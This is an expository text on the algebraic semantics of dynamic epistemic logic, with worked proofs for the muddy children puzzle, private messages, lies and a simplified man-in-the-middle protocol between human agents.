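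The update inequality connects the two modalities. Let n be □_A[f_A(q)]m, the proposition that Anne believes that m will hold after the action she thinks is happening. By the adjoint property of belief, f_A(n) ≤ [f_A(q)]m, and so f_A(n)·f_A(q) ≤ m. The update inequality then gives f_A(n·q) ≤ m. Moving f_A and q back to the right yields

□_A[f_A(q)]m ≤ [q]□_A m.

So we can predict what Anne will believe after q from what she believes now and how q looks to her. This is one direction of the knowledge axiom from the possible-worlds theory, and it can be proved without negation or preconditions.

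The same method works for the secret reading of the letter. To prove that Anne will believe p, we show w·q ≤ □_A p, which is equivalent to f_A(w·q) ≤ p. The update inequality and the calculation above give f_A(w·q) ≤ w·q. Since w ≤ p, we have w·q ≤ p·q, and p·q ≤ p because reading the letter does not change whether p is true. For Bob, f_B(w·q) ≤ (w ∨ v)·1 = w ∨ v. In both w and v, Anne does not know whether p is true, so after the secret reading Bob believes she does not know. Baltag, Coecke and Sadrzadeh, in *Reasoning about Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, use the same steps to show that a referee who secretly looks at a tossed coin learns how it landed.

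These proofs can show that Bob believes something but not that he fails to believe something, because the inequality only puts an upper bound on f_B(w·q), and a smaller appearance means more beliefs. The axioms do not rule out f_B(w·q) = w, in which case he would believe p. To prove that he remains ignorant, we need equality, which we can get, for example, by assuming a strong system in which w and q form a coherent pair. Security applications often need such proofs to show that an eavesdropper does not learn a secret.

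The map on actions f_A has an adjoint too, also written □_A, for which q ≤ □_A q′ holds exactly when f_A(q) ≤ q′. It represents Anne's belief that the action q′ is happening, whereas the 1998 theory has formulas only for beliefs about propositions. If we fix m instead of q in the update m·q, the resulting map has an adjoint that sends m′ to the most general action that is sure to lead from m to m′.

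### Getting the worlds back

An atom of M is an element other than ⊥ that has nothing strictly between itself and ⊥. When M consists of sets of worlds, the atoms are the single worlds. Suppose that every element of M is the join of the atoms below it. Then we can define a relation between atoms s and s′ for Anne:

s →_A s′ exactly when s′ ≤ f_A(s).

This means that Anne considers s′ possible from s. The relation determines f_A, because f_A(s) is the join of the atoms s′ she considers possible from s, and f_A preserves joins. By the adjoint property, s ≤ □_A m exactly when f_A(s) ≤ m, which holds exactly when s′ ≤ m for every s′ that Anne considers possible from s, as in the possible-worlds definition of belief. In a strong system, the secret reading gives f_B(w·q) = w ∨ v, so Bob's relation links w·q to w and v but not to itself, as in the three-world model of the secret reading.

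If M has no atoms, there may be no relation to recover, but □_A is still defined. To show how closely the two theories match, Baltag and colleagues prove that the models of the 1998 theory embed in the algebra.

### Kernels, refutations and announcements

The kernel of q is the weakest proposition under which q cannot happen. It always exists because the join of all propositions that rule q out also rules q out. For two such propositions m and m′, (m ∨ m′)·q = m·q ∨ m′·q = ⊥ ∨ ⊥ = ⊥, and the same holds for any number of them. In terms of the dynamic modality, the kernel is [q]⊥. By the law for composition, the kernel of q•q′ is [q] applied to the kernel of q′, so the sequence is impossible exactly when q′ would be impossible after q.

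The 1998 theory starts from preconditions instead, but a precondition may not exist in M. Baltag and colleagues show this with a lattice of five elements: ⊥, ⊤ and three elements a, b and c between them, none of which entails another. Suppose the kernel of q is a, so q can happen in b and c but not in a. Then b and c would have to entail the precondition of q, and a must not entail it. The only element that both b and c entail is ⊤, but a entails ⊤ too, so no element of the lattice is true exactly when q can happen.

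Baltag and colleagues mistakenly explain this by saying that a has no complement. A complement of a is an element whose join with a is ⊤ and whose greatest lower bound with a is ⊥. Both b and c satisfy both conditions, so a has two complements, and the problem is that neither is *the* negation of a. In a distributive lattice, an element has at most one complement and may have none. For example, a has no complement in the three-element lattice ⊥ < a < ⊤.

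This is why refutations are easier to define than announcements. A public refutation of m, which tells everyone that m is false, is an action q whose kernel is m and that looks like itself to every agent. This definition makes sense for every m, although Q may not contain such an action. In a private refutation, f_A(q) = q for the agents who receive the message and f_A(q) = 1 for the others. A refutation that nobody receives only tests whether m fails. A public announcement of m must also look like itself to every agent, but its kernel must have m as its complement. In the five-element lattice, a public action with kernel a would count as an announcement of both b and c. This cannot happen in a lattice with ordinary negation, where reading "p" aloud is both the announcement of p and the refutation of ¬p.

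The 2004 paper uses scientific theories to show why someone might want a lattice without negation. The elements of M are theories, meaning sets of sentences closed under deduction, and a theory that contains more sentences is lower in the order. The sentences that a theory leaves out do not normally form a theory, so theories have no negation in M. The actions are experiments, and the paper follows Karl Popper in assuming that an experiment can refute a theory but never prove one. If an experiment refutes any theories, its kernel is the weakest theory it refutes, and it also refutes every theory that contains this one. Since f_A maps both theories and experiments, it can represent a scientist who misunderstands a theory or misinterprets a result.

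### Facts

Baltag and colleagues define a fact as a proposition φ such that φ·q ≤ φ for every action q in Q, so once φ is true, no action can make it false. The inequality is equivalent to φ ≤ [q]φ by the adjoint property.

The 2004 definition of a fact was stricter and required [q]φ = φ for every q. Read literally, this makes ⊤ the only fact. Q contains the impossible action ⊥, and m·⊥ = ⊥ for every m, so [⊥]φ is always ⊤ and [⊥]φ = φ holds only if φ = ⊤. The 2007 definition avoids the problem because its condition for q = ⊥ is φ ≤ ⊤, which is always true.

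Baltag and colleagues describe the facts as the "non-epistemic part" of the system, and Sadrzadeh contrasts the fact that a coin shows heads with the epistemic proposition that Anne knows it does. The definition does not draw this line. If p is a fact, then for every action q,

f_A(□_A p · q) ≤ f_A(□_A p)·f_A(q) ≤ p·f_A(q) ≤ p.

The first step is the update inequality, the second follows from the adjoint property, and the last holds because f_A(q) is also an action in Q and cannot make p false. By the adjoint property, □_A p · q ≤ □_A p, so "Anne believes p" is also a fact, as is "Bob believes that Anne believes p". Facts here are permanent propositions, and they can concern what agents believe. "Bob does not know p" is not a fact, because it can become false if Anne tells him p.

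The same argument shows that an agent who believes a fact keeps believing it whatever happens, even if the belief is mistaken. This expresses perfect memory for knowledge, but it is a strong assumption for belief.

Whether a proposition is a fact depends on which actions Q contains. The laws allow Q to include flipping a coin, but "the coin shows heads" is then no longer a fact. Baltag and colleagues consider only actions that change information. In *Reasoning About Factual Games Using Information Updates*, Panangaden, Phillips and colleagues regard this as insufficient for some purposes, such as security.

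### What the axioms assume about agents

As in possible-worlds models, the agents are logically omniscient. If m ≤ m′, then f_A(□_A m) ≤ m ≤ m′, and therefore □_A m ≤ □_A m′. Since belief also preserves "and", they believe everything that follows from their combined beliefs. This follows from defining belief as an adjoint, so a theory of agents with limited reasoning would need a different definition, rather than just one axiom fewer.

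Sadrzadeh begins her thesis by listing omniscience among the defects of Hintikka's epistemic logic that she wants to remove, but she later narrows her aim. She wants what agents know to depend on which communications they have access to, but they still know all the consequences of what they know. The 2007 paper leaves this problem to future work and suggests making consequence itself relative to the "logical" actions available to each agent, so that drawing a conclusion would use up resources.

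The axioms assume much less about whether beliefs are true or whether agents are aware of them. Each condition in the following table is optional and equivalent to the corresponding law of belief.

| Condition on f_A, for every m | Law of belief | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| m ≤ f_A(m) | □_A m ≤ m | What Anne believes is true |
| f_A(m) = ⊥ only if m = ⊥ | □_A ⊥ = ⊥ | Anne never believes a contradiction |
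| f_A(f_A(m)) ≤ f_A(m) | □_A m ≤ □_A □_A m | Anne believes that she believes what she believes |

Sadrzadeh derives the law in the last row from the condition beside it. By the adjoint property, f_A(□_A m) ≤ m. The condition then gives f_A(f_A(□_A m)) ≤ f_A(□_A m) ≤ m, and moving f_A to the right twice yields □_A m ≤ □_A □_A m. The principle that agents know what they do not know is harder to add, because we cannot state it unless M has negation.

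M contains the situations at every stage, so a condition on all m also applies after every action. If we require m ≤ f_B(m) throughout M, Bob can never have a false belief, so we can't represent the secret reading of the letter. The second condition is optional too. An agent with f_A(m) = ⊥ for every m believes everything in every situation, but she still satisfies all the axioms as long as actions look to her as they are.

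Finally, all agents update in the same way, an assumption that Baltag and colleagues call "uniform rationality". Agents can differ in how a situation or an action appears to them, but each combines these two appearances with the same operation. The appearance maps can represent some differences in how people respond to information. For example, if Bob pays no attention to Anne's messages, we can set f_B(q) = 1 for each message q. But f_B(q) depends only on q, so if Bob listens to Anne only when he already believes that she has read the letter, we have to replace each message by two actions, one that he listens to and one that he ignores.

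Baltag and colleagues consider it sensible, and perhaps necessary, to let each agent update in its own way. They propose using category theory, a general theory of mathematical structures and the maps between them. Sadrzadeh sketches the idea in an appendix, where each agent gets a separate update operation and the appearance maps become maps between these operations. She leaves the application to logical omniscience for later.

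## How does the algebra solve the muddy children puzzle?

In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except her own. Their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that she herself is muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same moment. After k − 1 rounds in which they all answer "I don't know", the muddy children know that they are muddy. *Tool support for reasoning in display calculi* (2016) notes that this takes 99 rounds if there are a hundred children and all are muddy.

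A single muddy child sees no mud on the others, so she knows she is muddy as soon as the father has spoken. If two children are muddy, each sees one muddy forehead and can reason that the other would have known at once if she herself were clean. When the other child says "I don't know", she can therefore conclude that she is muddy. Baltag and colleagues turn this argument into a short calculation in an epistemic system.

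### The encoding

Number the children 1 to n. For each set β of children, M contains a state s_β in which exactly the children in β are muddy. With three children there are eight states, from s_∅, where nobody is muddy, to s_123, where everybody is. Since child i cannot see her own forehead, each state looks to her like a choice between two:

f_i(s_β) = s_β∖{i} ∨ s_β∪{i}.

For example, f_1(s_12) = s_12 ∨ s_2. M also contains the fact D_i that child i is muddy and the fact D_∅ that no child is muddy. These satisfy s_β ≤ D_i for every child i in β, and s_∅ ≤ D_∅.

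Q contains two actions, which look like themselves to every child:

- **The father's announcement, q0**, has the kernel D_∅, so it cannot happen if nobody is muddy.
- **A round of "I don't know" answers, q**, has the kernel □_1 D_1 ∨ … ∨ □_n D_n, so it cannot happen if some child knows that she is muddy.

The announcement "at least one of you is muddy" is a public refutation of "nobody is muddy", and the children's "I don't know" answers together are a public refutation of "some child knows that she is muddy". The encoding therefore needs no negation. Child 1's final "I know" would be harder to encode, because it refutes "child 1 does not know that she is muddy", and a lattice without negation may not contain this proposition. Additional actions with other kernels and appearances can represent a child who lies or children who secretly confer.

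When two or more children are muddy, all of them can already see that somebody is, so it may seem that the father tells them nothing. Let m be D_1 ∨ D_2 ∨ D_3, "somebody is muddy". In state s_12 every child knows m. But applying f_1 and then f_2 gives

f_2(f_1(s_12)) = f_2(s_12) ∨ f_2(s_2) = s_12 ∨ s_1 ∨ s_2 ∨ s_∅.

Since s_∅ does not entail m, child 1 does not know that child 2 knows m. The announcement removes s_∅ from this join. It removes s_∅ however many appearance maps we apply, because f_i(q0) = q0 for every child. The usual axiomatic proofs use a common knowledge operator for this purpose, and Sadrzadeh points out that the algebraic proof does not use one.

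### Three children, two of them muddy

Suppose that children 1 and 2 are muddy and child 3 is clean. We want to show that child 1 knows she is muddy after the announcement and one round of answers:

s_12 ≤ [q0•q]□_1 D_1.

Moving the modalities to the left gives a series of equivalent statements:

s_12·(q0•q) ≤ □_1 D_1 (adjoint of update)

(s_12·q0)·q ≤ □_1 D_1 (law for composition)

f_1((s_12·q0)·q) ≤ D_1 (adjoint of appearance)

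The update inequality, applied once for each action, puts an upper bound on the left-hand side:

f_1((s_12·q0)·q) ≤ (f_1(s_12)·f_1(q0))·f_1(q)

= ((s_12 ∨ s_2)·q0)·q

= (s_12·q0)·q ∨ (s_2·q0)·q.

It is enough to show that both parts of this join entail D_1. For the real state s_12, this follows because s_12 ≤ D_1 and no action can make a fact false.

In the rival state s_2 child 1 is clean, so D_1 is false there, and the proof has to show that (s_2·q0)·q is impossible. This is where child 2's reasoning comes in. If child 2 were the only muddy child, the father's announcement would be enough for her:

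f_2(s_2·q0) ≤ f_2(s_2)·q0 = (s_2 ∨ s_∅)·q0 = s_2·q0 ∨ ⊥ ≤ D_2.

s_∅·q0 is ⊥ because s_∅ entails D_∅, the kernel of q0. The adjoint property then gives s_2·q0 ≤ □_2 D_2. Since □_2 D_2 entails the kernel of q, (s_2·q0)·q = ⊥, which entails D_1. Child 1 can rule out s_2 because child 2 would not have answered "I don't know" in that state. Exchanging the two children gives the proof for child 2.

In the 2004 version of this calculation, Baltag and colleagues mistakenly write child 2's view of s_2 as s_2 ∨ s_12, although their own definition gives s_2 ∨ s_∅. With the wrong value, child 2 would know that she was muddy before her father said anything, and the proof would not depend on his announcement. The later versions use the correct value.

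### Any number of muddy children

Write qʳ for r rounds of answers, with q⁰ = 1. The general claim is that for every set β of k children and every child j in β,

s_β·(q0•qᵏ⁻¹) ≤ □_j D_j.

The proof is by induction on k. If k = 1, child j sees no mud, and the calculation for s_2·q0 above applies with j in place of 2.

For larger k, assume the claim for all sets of k − 1 children. By the same steps as before, it is enough to show that

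(s_β ∨ s_β∖{j})·(q0•qᵏ⁻¹) ≤ D_j.

The part with s_β entails D_j because D_j is a fact. In the rival state s_β∖{j} only k − 1 children are muddy. By the assumption, any one of them, say child i, would know that she was muddy after k − 2 rounds:

s_β∖{j}·(q0•qᵏ⁻²) ≤ □_i D_i.

Since □_i D_i entails the kernel of q, one more round is impossible, so s_β∖{j}·(q0•qᵏ⁻¹) = ⊥. This completes the induction. In this last step, the 2007 paper mistakenly names child j, who is clean in the rival state, instead of i. The proof still holds because the kernel of q covers every child.

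It also follows that a state with k muddy children does not allow k rounds of "I don't know". With three children, the possible-worlds model of the puzzle loses states as follows:

| Events so far | States still possible |
|---|---|
| None | All eight |
| q0 | All except s_∅ |
| q0•q | s_12, s_13, s_23, s_123 |
| q0•q•q | s_123 |

According to Sadrzadeh, the textbook solution draws the initial model and then deletes worlds from it, with each deletion justified in ordinary language. In the algebra, a deletion is a term that becomes ⊥ during the calculation. The proof also does not need to list all 2ⁿ states.

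The children, like all agents in an epistemic system, are logically omniscient, and the kernel of q relies on this. If a slow child with enough information honestly said "I don't know", her answer would not be part of the action q, and the others would draw false conclusions by treating it as if it were.

### What the proof uses

The calculation uses the two adjoints, the update inequality, the law that update preserves joins, and the stated properties of facts and kernels. It is largely mechanical. We move the modalities to the left, replace each appearance by its value, split the joins and show that each remaining term either entails the fact we want or is impossible. Sadrzadeh and Dyckhoff (2009), in *Positive Logic with Adjoint Modalities*, follow a similar pattern in a sequent calculus and find the proofs simpler than those in traditional modal logics. A talk in the University of Liverpool's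 *Department Seminar Series* presented a calculus without negation whose Haskell implementation solves the puzzle automatically.

The proof does not use negation. In *The Algebra of Multi-Agent Dynamic Belief Revision*, Baltag and Sadrzadeh (2005) explain that they left it out deliberately because they consider the algebra simpler, more transparent and more general without it. They describe the kernel as a kind of "strong negation" of an action, and the proof uses kernels in place of negated statements.

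The proof also does not need the lattice M to satisfy the distributive law m ∧ (m′ ∨ m″) = (m ∧ m′) ∨ (m ∧ m″), because it never uses ∧ ("and"). It does repeatedly use the law (m ∨ m′)·q = m·q ∨ m′·q, but that is a different property.

The drawback of these savings is that the theorem establishes only what the children know *if* the rounds of answers take place. If q could not happen after s_12·q0, the left-hand side of the claim would be ⊥ and the claim would be trivially true. To show that the children can truthfully answer "I don't know", we must show that s_12·q0 does not entail the kernel of q. As with Bob's ignorance after the secret reading, the update inequality alone cannot establish this. Sadrzadeh and Dyckhoff accept a related limit in their calculus, which can express and prove only the positive claims about the puzzle.

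In a strong system in which s_12 and q0 form a coherent pair, f_1(s_12·q0) equals s_12·q0 ∨ s_2·q0, so child 1 still considers it possible that she is clean. Even then, if the lattice is not distributive, s_12·q0 could entail "child 1, 2 or 3 knows that she is muddy" without entailing it of any particular child, just as a entails b ∨ c but neither b nor c in the five-element lattice used earlier to discuss preconditions. The round of answers would then be impossible. This cannot happen in a possible-worlds model, where a single world belongs to a union of sets only if it belongs to one of them.

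### Why the same answer carries new information

The children say the same words in every round, and the encoding represents each round by the same element q with the same kernel, but the situation in which they speak changes. Before the first round, only a child who saw no mud could know that she was muddy, so the answers rule out the states with one muddy child. After that, a child who sees exactly one muddy forehead would know that she is muddy too, so the same answers now rule out the states with two muddy children, and therefore q•q ≠ q.

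In ordinary logic, a premise is available without limit. We can use it twice, leave it unused or change its place in the list. Linear logic, introduced by Jean-Yves Girard, rules out copying or dropping premises, and its non-commutative form rules out reordering them as well. Epistemic actions behave in this way, and the puzzle provides a counterexample to each of the three ordinary rules:

| Rule | What it would require | Counterexample |
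|---|---|---|
| Copying (contraction) | q ≤ q•q | With three muddy children, one round would do the work of two, and they would all know after a single round. |
| Dropping (weakening) | q0•q ≤ q0 | With two muddy children, "child 1 does not know that she is muddy" is true after q0 but false after q0•q. |
| Reordering (exchange) | q•q0 ≤ q0•q | With one muddy child, the children can all say "I don't know" before the father speaks but not afterwards. |

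The copying rule fails because q ≤ q•q would imply s_123·(q0•q) ≤ s_123·(q0•q•q) ≤ □_1 D_1, since update preserves order. Child 1 would then know after one round that it is dirty, but at that point it still considers s_23 possible. An action is a use-once resource in the sense that each occurrence of q in a proof stands for one round of answers. The action can be repeated, but a proof that needs two rounds has to contain q twice. Baltag and colleagues write that it matters whether there are unlimited "supplies" of an action.

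We can use D_1 as often as we like because m ∧ m = m for any proposition m, so propositions are not resources in this sense. Even for actions, only composition depends on the number of copies, since the greatest lower bound of q with itself is q.

The link to linear logic extends to its connectives. Composition • corresponds to the linear "and" that combines two resources, and the join corresponds to one of the linear forms of "or". Composition also has adjoints, which correspond to linear implication. For actions q and r, there is a most general action q\r such that

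q•x ≤ r exactly when x ≤ q\r.

So q\r is what remains to be done after q to complete r, just as a linear implication uses up one resource to produce another. Because the order of composition matters, there is a second adjoint, r/q, for what has to be done before q to complete r.

Joachim Lambek devised a similar calculus before linear logic existed. He used it to analyse the structure of sentences, where the number and order of the words also matter. The part of Baltag and colleagues' 2004 sequent calculus that deals only with actions is the Lambek calculus.

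## How are secrets, lies and tampered messages represented?

In the muddy children puzzle, the father's announcement and the rounds of answers appear to every child as what they are. A secret or a lie appears to at least one agent as something else, and an epistemic system represents this with f_A(q), which is how the action q appears to agent A.

### Hidden or misled

Baltag and colleagues distinguish two cases. If q < f_A(q), Anne considers the real action possible, along with others, and the action hides information from her, as an encrypted message does. If q ≰ f_A(q), she has ruled out the real action, and it misleads her.

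When Bob wonders whether Anne has read the letter, f_B(q) is a join that contains q, so the reading is only hidden from him. The secret reading, where f_B(q) = 1, belongs with the lies. Suppose that q ≤ 1. Update preserves order, so w·q ≤ w·1 = w. Since w is a single world, w·q is either ⊥ or w. It is not ⊥, because Anne can read "p" at w, and it is not w, because Anne knows p after reading but does not know it at w. So q ≰ 1, and Bob is misled although nobody has told him anything.

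The comparison is reliable only for a definite action, not for a choice between several. Suppose a fault swaps two messages, so that q looks to Bob like q′ and q′ looks like q. Then f_B(q ∨ q′) = q ∨ q′, the same result as if he saw both messages correctly, but he is wrong whichever message was sent.

Anonymous messages are a pure case of hiding. Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymous Public Announcements*, study announcements whose content is public while the announcer's identity may not be. In the algebra, we can let q_i be the action in which agent i announces m. If someone other than Bob wrote the message, it looks to him like the join of all the q_j for agents j other than himself. By the update inequality, his view afterwards is at most

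f_B(s)·(q_1 ∨ q_2 ∨ …),

where s is the real situation. Any q_j that is impossible in every situation Bob considers possible drops out. If only one remains, he knows who wrote the message. Ågotnes and colleagues make the corresponding point about a post on a message board, which can give its author away without a signature. They add that readers who assume that the author wanted to stay anonymous may learn even more, because they can also rule out anyone whom the message would have exposed.

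An outsider may suspect a secret action without knowing whether it is happening. Suppose the outsider Clara suspects a hidden action q even when nothing is happening, so that f_C(1) = 1 ∨ q. If she were unsuspecting, with f_C(1) = 1, she would believe that nothing is happening, which in the algebra is 1 ≤ □_C 1. The suspicious Clara does not believe this, provided that q ≰ 1. As with Bob's doubts about the closed letter, suspicion about the action 1 is not enough to change her view of the situation. For her to doubt what others know after a secret message q, the message itself must look to her like 1 ∨ q. Her view afterwards is then at most f_C(s) ∨ f_C(s)·q, and the message is hidden from her but does not mislead her.

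### Learning in groups

In their 2005 paper on belief revision, Baltag and Sadrzadeh build private messages out of two simpler operations. A test m?n can happen only in worlds where m is true and n is false. It leaves those worlds unchanged, and it looks like 1 to every agent. For a group G of agents, the learning operator L_G turns an action q into the action L_G q, in which q happens and the members of G jointly learn that it is happening. It has the same kernel as q, and

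f_A(L_G q) = L_G q if A is in G, and f_A(L_G q) = 1 otherwise.

A truthful announcement of m to the group G is written L_G(m?⊥), and a refutation of m to the group is written L_G(⊤?m). If G contains every agent, these are the public announcement and the public refutation of m.

A test that no agent observes is secret but misleads nobody. In these systems, two actions that have the same effect on every proposition are equal. Choosing between the test and doing nothing has the same effect as doing nothing, so (m?n) ∨ 1 = 1, which means m?n ≤ 1. "Nothing happened" is therefore a true but incomplete description of the test. It becomes false when some agent learns the result.

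Let r = L_{A,B}(m?⊥) be a secret message in which Anne tells Bob that m is true. It looks like r to both of them, so Anne believes that Bob takes it for r, Bob believes that Anne believes this, and so on to any depth. To Clara it looks like 1, the action in which nothing happens. If she secretly intercepts the message and lets it pass, Baltag and Sadrzadeh represent the action by L_C r.

Here their definition goes wrong. Anne and Bob do not belong to the group {C}, so L_C r looks to them like 1, and they fail to notice their own conversation. The repair is to let outsiders see whatever they would have seen of q alone:

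f_A(L_G q) = f_A(q) if A is not in G.

Nothing changes for announcements and refutations, because the test inside them looks like 1 to everyone. The interception L_C r now looks like r to Anne and Bob. Clara learns m if m is a fact. Anne believes that Clara has noticed nothing, since f_C(f_A(L_C r)) = f_C(r) = 1.

### A child who lies

Baltag and colleagues also consider a muddy children puzzle in which only child 1 is muddy. She sees no mud on the others, so after the father's announcement q0 she concludes that she is muddy, but she says "I don't know" along with everyone else. This round of answers is written ℓ. Child 1 knows that she is lying, so f_1(ℓ) = ℓ. The other children mistake it for an honest round q, so f_j(ℓ) = q for every j ≠ 1.

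The claim is that each clean child j then believes that she is muddy:

s_1 ≤ [q0•ℓ]□_j D_j.

As in the honest puzzle, we move the modalities to the left and apply the update inequality. It is then enough to show that

(f_j(s_1)·f_j(q0))·f_j(ℓ) = ((s_1 ∨ s_1j)·q0)·q = (s_1·q0)·q ∨ (s_1j·q0)·q ≤ D_j.

In the real state s_1, child 1 knows after the announcement that she is muddy, so an honest round of "I don't know" is impossible and (s_1·q0)·q = ⊥. The other part entails D_j because s_1j ≤ D_j and D_j is a fact. Child j reasons correctly but eliminates the real state, because the action she believes she saw could not have happened there.

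With three children, the lie also misleads the clean children about each other. Child 2 now believes that children 1 and 2 are the muddy ones. She expects child 3, who can see both of them, to believe this too:

f_3((s_12·q0)·q) ≤ ((s_12 ∨ s_123)·q0)·q ≤ D_2.

Child 3, however, has drawn the same conclusion about herself. She believes that children 1 and 3 are muddy and that child 2 is clean. So child 2 is right that child 3 sees mud on child 1, but wrong about herself and about what child 3 thinks of her.

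In the published encoding, Baltag and colleagues state the result for clean children j with 1 < j ≤ k, where k is the number of muddy children. Here k = 1, so the range is empty; it should run up to n. They also give ℓ a kernel that excludes situations in which child 1 knows she is clean or another child knows she is muddy. This would let a child who does not know whether she is muddy perform the lie. The kernel should also contain "child 1 does not know that she is muddy", but a lattice without negation may have no such element. The proof is unaffected, because it uses only how ℓ looks to the other children.

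### A message altered in transit

In a man-in-the-middle attack, an outsider changes messages between two parties who believe they are communicating directly. Baltag and colleagues model a simplified version in which Anne knows whether p is true and sends Bob the answer in encrypted form. Clara cannot read the message, but she has noticed that the encryption lets her turn any message into its opposite. She intercepts Anne's message, reverses it and passes it on.

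Let s be the situation in which p is true and t the situation in which p is false. The encoding represents "p is false" as a separate fact p̄, with p ∧ p̄ = ⊥ and p ∨ p̄ = ⊤, so s ≤ p and t ≤ p̄. At the start, f_A(s) = s and f_A(t) = t, while both situations look like s ∨ t to Bob and Clara. The four main actions are as follows.

| Action | What happens | Kernel | To Anne | To Bob | To Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
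| α | Anne sends "p", Bob receives "not p" | p̄ | α′ | β′ | α ∨ β |
| β | Anne sends "not p", Bob receives "p" | p | β′ | α′ | α ∨ β |
| α′ | Anne sends "p", Bob receives "p" | p̄ | α′ | α′ | α′ ∨ β′ ∨ γ |
| β′ | Anne sends "not p", Bob receives "not p" | p | β′ | β′ | α′ ∨ β′ ∨ γ |

In a fifth action, γ, Anne sends Bob a meaningless message. When Clara does not interfere, she cannot tell γ from a real message.

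The attack α involves both secrecy and deception. Clara does not know which message she has reversed, but she considers α one of the possible actions. Anne and Bob each mistake α for an ordinary delivery, and they disagree about which one.

Suppose that p is true and the attack takes place. Baltag and colleagues show that Anne then believes that Bob believes p, which is s·α ≤ □_A□_B p:

f_B(f_A(s·α)) ≤ f_B(s·α′) ≤ (s ∨ t)·α′ = s·α′ ≤ p.

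The first step uses f_A(s) = s and f_A(α) = α′, and the second uses Bob's view of s and of α′. The term t·α′ drops out because Anne cannot honestly send the message "p" when p is false. The last step holds because p is a fact.

They stop there, but the same data also give Bob's false belief:

f_B(s·α) ≤ (s ∨ t)·β′ = t·β′ ≤ p̄.

Now s·β′ drops out, so Bob eliminates the real situation and believes p̄.

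We can also work out what Clara believes:

f_C(s·α) ≤ (s ∨ t)·(α ∨ β) = s·α ∨ t·β.

In s·α Anne believes p and Bob believes p̄, while in t·β Anne believes p̄ and Bob believes p. Clara therefore knows that they now disagree about p, but she cannot tell from these calculations which of them is right.

### Can secrecy be proved?

In this example, Baltag and colleagues derive that the attack leaves Anne satisfied, and they describe the example as a proof that a simple security protocol is correct. A security analyst would also want to know that Clara has not learned p, but the axioms cannot establish that.

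The calculation for Clara only bounds f_C(s·α) from above, so the obstacle is the same as for Bob's ignorance after the secret reading. The axioms alone cannot prove that an agent does not believe something, because they allow an agent to whom every proposition looks like ⊥ and who therefore believes everything.

Even if we fix Clara's initial view as s ∨ t, every situation that an action produces could still look like ⊥ to her. Also requiring her beliefs to be consistent, so that only ⊥ looks like ⊥, is not enough. Each of the five actions lies below its appearance to Clara, so the axioms still allow every situation produced by these actions to look to her exactly as it is. In that system f_C(s·α) = s·α, and Clara knows p after tampering with a message that she cannot read.

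For a proof of secrecy we need the update inequality to be an equality here, as it is in a strong system when s and α are atoms. Then

f_C(s·α) = s·α ∨ t·β.

If Clara believed p, then t·β would entail p as well as p̄, so it would be ⊥. But β is impossible only in situations that entail its kernel p, and t does not entail p, because t ≤ p̄ and t ≠ ⊥. So Clara does not believe p. The same argument with the two situations exchanged shows that she does not believe p̄.

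The same assumption is needed to show that Anne's belief about Bob is false. The inequality shows that Bob believes p̄, but it does not rule out that he also believes p, in which case f_B(s·α) = ⊥. In a strong system f_B(s·α) = t·β′, which is not ⊥, so Bob does not believe p and Anne is mistaken. The mistakes of Bob and of the clean children in the muddy children puzzle are easier to prove, because their beliefs contradict a fact about the real situation and are therefore false whenever that situation is possible.

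We could instead try to show that "Clara believes p after α" is not derivable from the description of the protocol. In a complete calculus, this is a weaker result than a proof of ignorance, which would show that Clara remains ignorant of p in every system that fits the description. Underivability shows only that the statement fails in at least one such system, so the protocol does not force her to learn p. To prove underivability, one system where the statement fails is enough, such as the strong system just described. Without such a system, we would have to rule out every possible derivation.

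### Lies in possible-worlds models

The possible-worlds theory does not have this difficulty, because a model fixes exactly which worlds each agent considers possible. It also gives a more detailed account of lying. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), van Ditmarsch classifies announcements by what the speaker believes, leaving aside the intention to deceive. When Anne tells Bob "p", three events are possible.

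| Event | Precondition | Events Anne considers possible | Events Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *truthful* | □_A p | *truthful* | *truthful* |
| *lying* | □_A ¬p | *lying* | *truthful* |
| *bluffing* | ¬□_A p ∧ ¬□_A ¬p | *bluffing* | *truthful* |

In the algebra, f_B(*lying*) = *truthful*, just as the lying round ℓ looks like the honest round q. The child who knows that she is muddy and says "I don't know" is lying by this definition. Van Ditmarsch points out that she could also lie without speaking, by standing still when the children have agreed to step forward as soon as they know.

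Whether a speaker is truthful depends on what she believes, not on whether her statement is true. If Anne wrongly believes ¬p and says "p", she is lying, and Bob gains a true belief about p and a false one about Anne. If she wrongly believes p and says so, she is truthful but mistaken. Clara's attack doesn't fit this classification because she asserts nothing in her own name. She knows that Bob will receive a false message, but not what it will say.

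Removing worlds, as in Plaza's logic, cannot represent a lie, because an agent who considers the actual world possible still considers it possible afterwards. Van Ditmarsch removes links between worlds instead. After Anne says "p", Bob no longer considers possible any world in which she does not believe p, while Anne's links stay the same.

A lie by Anne, who is one of the agents, also differs from a lie by an outsider. Logicians often represent "Anne truthfully announces p" as an announcement of □_A p by an unnamed outside speaker. If we represent Anne's lie as an outsider's lie that □_A p, everyone accepts it, including Anne, who then believes that she believes p. Since she knows that p is false, her beliefs become inconsistent. The outside speaker also has no uncertainty about anything, so it can lie but cannot bluff.

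The reduction axiom for a listener who believes the lie is

[*lying*]□_B m ↔ (□_A ¬p → □_B[*truthful*]m).

If Anne can tell the lie, Bob will believe m after it exactly when he already believes that m would be true after an honest announcement. Unlike the update inequality, this equivalence also lets us prove ignorance. For any fact r that Anne has not mentioned, Bob will believe r after the lie exactly when he already believes □_A p → r. So if he considers it possible that r is false and Anne believes p, we can prove that the lie does not make him believe r.

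A liar can also learn from the response to a lie. Van Ditmarsch analyses a riddle in which Anne has the number 2 and Bob has 3. Each knows only their own number and that the two are consecutive natural numbers, counting from 0. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bob's number, which reveals that she does not have 0. As far as she can tell, Bob has 1 or 3. Bob then lies that he knows her number. He would know it if he had 1, so Anne concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. She believes this but is mistaken. If she had 4, she would have expected Bob to have 3 or 5. He could not have known her number in either case, so she would not have believed him. Bob therefore learns from her announcement that she has 2, so he now does know her number.

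A lie can become true because the listener accepts it. Suppose that p is false, that Bob does not know whether p is true, and that a speaker he trusts tells him "p is true or you believe it". The statement is false, but Bob accepts it and keeps only the worlds where it was true, which are worlds where p is true. He now believes p, so the statement has become true.

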